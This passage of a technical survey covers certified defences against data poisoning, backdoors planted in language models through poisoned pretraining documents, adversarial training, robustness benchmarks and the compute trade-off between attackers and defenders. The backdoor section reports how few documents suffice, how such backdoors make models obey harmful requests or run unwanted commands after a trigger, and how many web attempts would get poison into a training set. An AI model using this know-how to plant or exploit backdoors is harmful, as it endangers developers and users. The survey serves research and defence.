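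Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 added examples, or about 0.8% of the training set. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they certified at least half against nine added examples, or about 0.02%.

The certificate reduces accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Withstanding 500 additions takes a lead of about 1,000 votes, which requires at least that many models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each model gets at most 60. That can be enough for learning to classify digits, but photographs require far more. The guarantee also covers only about half of the test images at these attack sizes, while an ordinary network labels over 99% of MNIST correctly when nobody attacks.

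*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example in several models, in a pattern that limits how many votes one example can affect. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of this limit if each model learns from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, stronger certificates will have to come mainly from learners that need less data rather than from better voting.

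### Poisoned documents in language-model training

Language models train on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Most attacks on this data are meant to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below.

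Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents had no clear effect. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text, so the 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

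The result also held when the model stayed the same, which matters because larger models may learn more from each example and could have offset the dilution that way. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

These were simple backdoors with easily measured effects, and Anthropic limits its claim to low-stakes behaviour of this kind. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

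*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more serious backdoor, which made a software agent run an unwanted command. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it was stronger in larger models. At 0.0005%, or about 2,500 documents, it was much weaker and worked only occasionally, so 250 documents is not a general threshold.

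Larger models do not always retain more of the poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another that needed no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. Ordinary training data may contradict a general opinion about a company, but it contains nothing about a secret trigger.

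### Fractions or counts

The right way to measure the attacker's budget depends on whether honest data affect the behaviour the attacker wants to change. Every honest record helps to estimate a mean, so doubling the honest data halves the effect of a fixed number of false records. Similarly, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's overall loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction.

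A backdoor is different because its trigger rarely appears in clean text. The attacker may control only 0.00016% of the training set but nearly all the examples that contain the trigger, much as a strong adversary can control every reward from a rarely played arm. This is consistent with the results on malicious noise because they bound the average error, and a model that fails only on a trigger nobody else uses can have almost perfect average accuracy.

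In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) partly explain why dilution matters so little. In their simplified model, when the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, a classifier with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while one that learns its own features needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The required strength still rises as the fraction falls, so the theory does not predict a constant count of poisoned examples.

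Fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples more than on their share of the data. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor in how it used software tools. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean examples mainly helped the attacker because they taught the model to behave normally without the trigger.

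The number of poisoned examples is still an incomplete measure of an attacker's budget, because poisoning some examples has more effect than poisoning others. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only which examples were poisoned, keeping their number, the model, the trigger and the target behaviour fixed. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A test that poisons examples at random can therefore badly underestimate an attacker who chooses them carefully.

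The constant count also depends on training one model on all the data. With partitioning, a developer who doubles the data can train twice as many models, so the vote can withstand roughly twice as many poisoned examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these certificates also cover backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. For language models, partitioning would make each model drastically smaller. Withstanding 250 added documents takes at least 501 models, even if they would all agree without the poison. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion.

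For an attacker outside the company, much of the difficulty is getting poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues simulated adding comments to web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would get through crawling and filtering into a training set. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. If the developer filtered out half of the remaining poison, the attacker would need twice as many attempts to place the same 250 documents.

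## Adversarial training and the budget on each input

An attacker can target a model after its release even if its training set contained no poisoned examples. The attacker can change a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a trained classifier will mislabel it. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In this setting, the attacker's budget limits how much each input can change, and it resets for each input.

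The limit is usually written ε, though it is unrelated to the contamination fraction. In the most common version, it caps the change to each pixel. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the usual cap is 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in every photograph by up to 8. The corruption budget C, which adds up changes over all rounds, would eventually run out under such an attack.

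### Training on the worst permitted change

The standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They choose the model's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and S is the set of permitted changes. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause by choosing δ from S, and the developer trains the model to solve the outer minimum. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no permitted change to that input can make the model misclassify it.

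Adversarial training solves both problems approximately, by repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random permitted change to each.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Trim any change that now exceeds the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

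On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2. An ordinary update takes one pass forwards and one backwards through the network, so theirs took eight of each. Later work usually uses ten attack steps, which makes an update nine times as expensive as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. (The ratio is below eleven because an attack step does not need gradients for the weights.)

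Training can fail when the attack used in it takes less computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that takes a single large step, it learned to handle that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to the stronger, multi-step attack. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against the multi-step attack.

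Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

### The extra data

Part of the difficulty is statistical. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of new ones. They also proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, regardless of the algorithm.

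Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has d measurements, whose means form the vector θ for the first class and −θ for the second, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose there are a million measurements, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 20. The learner can estimate θ by multiplying a single labelled example by its label. It then classifies a new input by the sign of the input's dot product with the estimate. Each entry of the estimate is almost pure noise, but the classifier combines a million of them and is right more than 99% of the time.

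An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.25 defeats the classifier completely. The correct class leads by about 1 per measurement on average, but the noisy estimate has entries of about 16 in absolute value, so the attacker can reduce the lead by 0.25 × 16, or 4, per measurement. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise in the estimate, which limits how much the attacker can reduce the lead. With about 30 examples, the classifier withstands the attack.

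When σ is of order d^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy requires order ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the robust requirement by more than a factor of order log d. The attacker in their proof makes the same change to every input in a class, so it does not need to see the trained model.

The size of this penalty depends on the data. In a second case studied by Schmidt and colleagues, every measurement is either 1 or −1, similar to the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Rounding each altered measurement back to 1 or −1 removes a small change, so a single training example is enough again. A learner restricted to linear classifiers, which cannot round, still needs many training examples.

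Developers have since generated the extra data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic ones. However, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that each doubling of the data improved both ordinary and certified accuracy by less than the previous doubling.

### The conflict with ordinary accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a second cost, which more data cannot remove. In its example, each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones, each barely related to the label. With 10,000 weak features, each might average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The average of all the weak features identifies the class more than 99% of the time.

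An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 makes the weak features look as if they came from the other class. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift that small does not change its sign.

The conflict follows from a version of the two-worlds argument. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature indicates the wrong class and the weak features indicate the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on at most 1% of inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, 95% of inputs look just like these cases, except that the strong feature is right. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of that 95% correct, which is 19% of all inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker.

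According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), the altered inputs in this construction are not proper adversarial examples. The objection has force because, with the numbers above, the combined weak evidence is so strong that someone who knew the true distributions would also assign a typical altered input to the other class. In contrast, a photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat after a small change.

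*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tests whether real images resemble the example. In standard data sets, photographs from different classes are far enough apart that small changes cannot turn one into another, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and attributes it to current training methods, but it gives no efficient way to learn such a classifier.

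Newer methods reduce the conflict between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy on attacked ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher accuracy on both than earlier adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 and two harder data sets. The comparison is with other robust models, so it does not show that robustness no longer lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Where image benchmarks stand

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, or under a stronger attack if someone finds one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from that leaderboard with ordinary models. The last column below gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy relative to a normally trained model of exactly the same architecture, counting only cases where a published result for such a model existed.

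| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | 8.5 points |

ImageNet contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10, in 1,000 classes. Normally trained models on the leaderboard score 0% under attack on both datasets, so adversarial training clearly improves robustness. But without an attack, the best normally trained ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0% accuracy, over 12 points higher than the most robust model.

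Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. In July 2026, Bunzel found that its newest model dated from 2024. His figures for some models are higher than those in Croce and colleagues' table. For example, he lists one CIFAR-10 model at 75.3% accuracy under attack, while they list it at 73.1%, probably because they include a stronger attack.

Results depend heavily on the attack, since an evaluator can only approximate the inner maximum. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reported tests of robust models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For eleven of the models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step version of the usual training attack.

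Robustness to small pixel changes can also come with new weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary model and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three robust ones. But adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage.

### How much computing power each side needs

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, mostly through larger models and more computation. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves robust training less than it improves ordinary training.

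Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on synthetic data sets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula for the loss. Their best model used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, a billion times as many, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 AI chips of the time. These estimates assume 2024 methods, and a better algorithm could change them.

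The formula also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%. In a small study, people did about equally well on the attacked images. The attack had changed roughly 10% of the images so much that their original labels no longer fit. Perfect accuracy on this benchmark would therefore require a model to give some answers that people consider wrong.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) directly compared the compute used by attackers and defenders of language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks used automated search to find short strings of text that caused mistakes when added to a message. In each round of adversarial training, the defender generated new attacks on the current model and trained it on them along with clean examples.

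On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation on one message succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation reduced the attack's success rate to less than 10%. This training used only about as much computation as ten such attacks, and the developer does it once, while the attacker has to repeat the attack computation for each message.

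At any fixed model size, the trend still favoured the attacker. When the defender doubled its spending on adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own spending. For example, if the attacker's spending had to grow only as the square root of the defender's, a hundredfold increase by the defender would require a tenfold increase by the attacker.

With adversarial training, larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues. Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others, while more attack computation reliably helped the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports results consistent with both findings for newer chat models.

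*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the adversarial training needed to reduce the success rate of attacks on spam classifiers to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. Larger models needed less computation relative to the amount used in their pretraining. Training against a weaker attack, which added random text, did not reach the target at any model size. Defences can also fail when the attacker changes method. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, models trained on attacks at the end of a message gained little protection against attacks at the beginning.

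### Adversarial training as a repeated game

The min-max objective is connected to regret. In each round of a T-round game, the defender picks a model and the attacker replies with the changes that increase that model's loss the most. The min-max value v is the lowest worst-case loss that any single model can achieve.

The model that achieves v has an average loss of at most v against these attacks, because no attack can push its loss higher. If the defender's regret is R, its average loss is at most R/T above that of the best fixed model, so it is at most v + R/T. Each attack was the worst possible one for the model it faced, so the defender's average loss is also the average worst-case loss of its models. At least one of those models has a worst-case loss no higher than that average. With 10,000 rounds and a regret of 100, some model in the sequence has a worst-case loss within 0.01 of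 the best possible.

*Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this scheme with multiplicative weights as the no-regret algorithm, but then trains by ordinary gradient descent, which follows the scheme only loosely. The training loop above also follows it only loosely. Neural networks have no general guarantee of low regret, because their loss is not a convex function of the weights. Some methods do include a no-regret algorithm, such as *WAT* (2023), which uses multiplicative weights to improve robustness on whichever class of images a model handles worst.

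Regret here also depends on whether the attacker sees the defender's random choices. Suppose the defender has two models, each of which fails under a different attack, and picks one at random in each round. An attacker who sees the choice can use the attack that defeats that model. The defender then loses all T rounds, while one of the two models would have lost at most half of them, so the regret is at least T/2. A randomised algorithm avoids this only if the attacker must act on the probabilities without seeing which model was drawn. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) finds that several earlier applications of online learning to adversarial training claimed vanishing regret without a valid guarantee, and re-examines what such guarantees assume about the adversary.

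The guarantee also doesn't cover the last model in the sequence, which is usually the one a developer would release. *Follow the Neurally-Perturbed Leader for Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that no-regret players in games like matching pennies can cycle indefinitely, with only their average choices converging. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) finds a similar problem in a simple classification game, where alternating between the best attack and the best response to it never converges, although a robust equilibrium exists.

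Developers want a model to make few mistakes, but the number of mistakes changes in jumps, so they train on a smooth substitute loss that is never lower than that number. Minimising the substitute keeps mistakes low, but an attacker who maximises it may only make an already wrong answer more wrong. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) therefore gives the developer and the attacker different objectives.

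### Why robust inputs do not protect feedback

A low-regret defender's average loss approaches v, but v may be high, and the attacker can impose that loss indefinitely. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes about 63,000 mistakes per million unaltered photographs and 263,000 when an attacker alters them all. The attacker can cause those 200,000 extra mistakes again in every further million. By contrast, when a bandit learner loses order C in total, its average loss per round shrinks as the game goes on, because the attacker's total corruption is limited.

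Adversarial training also assumes that the labels are correct. The developer creates the altered images and knows what each one shows, so nobody corrupts the feedback. If someone has relabelled the cats in the training set as dogs, adversarial training teaches the model to answer "dog" for each of those photographs and for every permitted variation of it, which makes the error more stable. Similarly, an advertising platform could have an image classifier that no altered picture can fool and still learn the wrong click rates from a bot that fakes clicks on genuine pictures.
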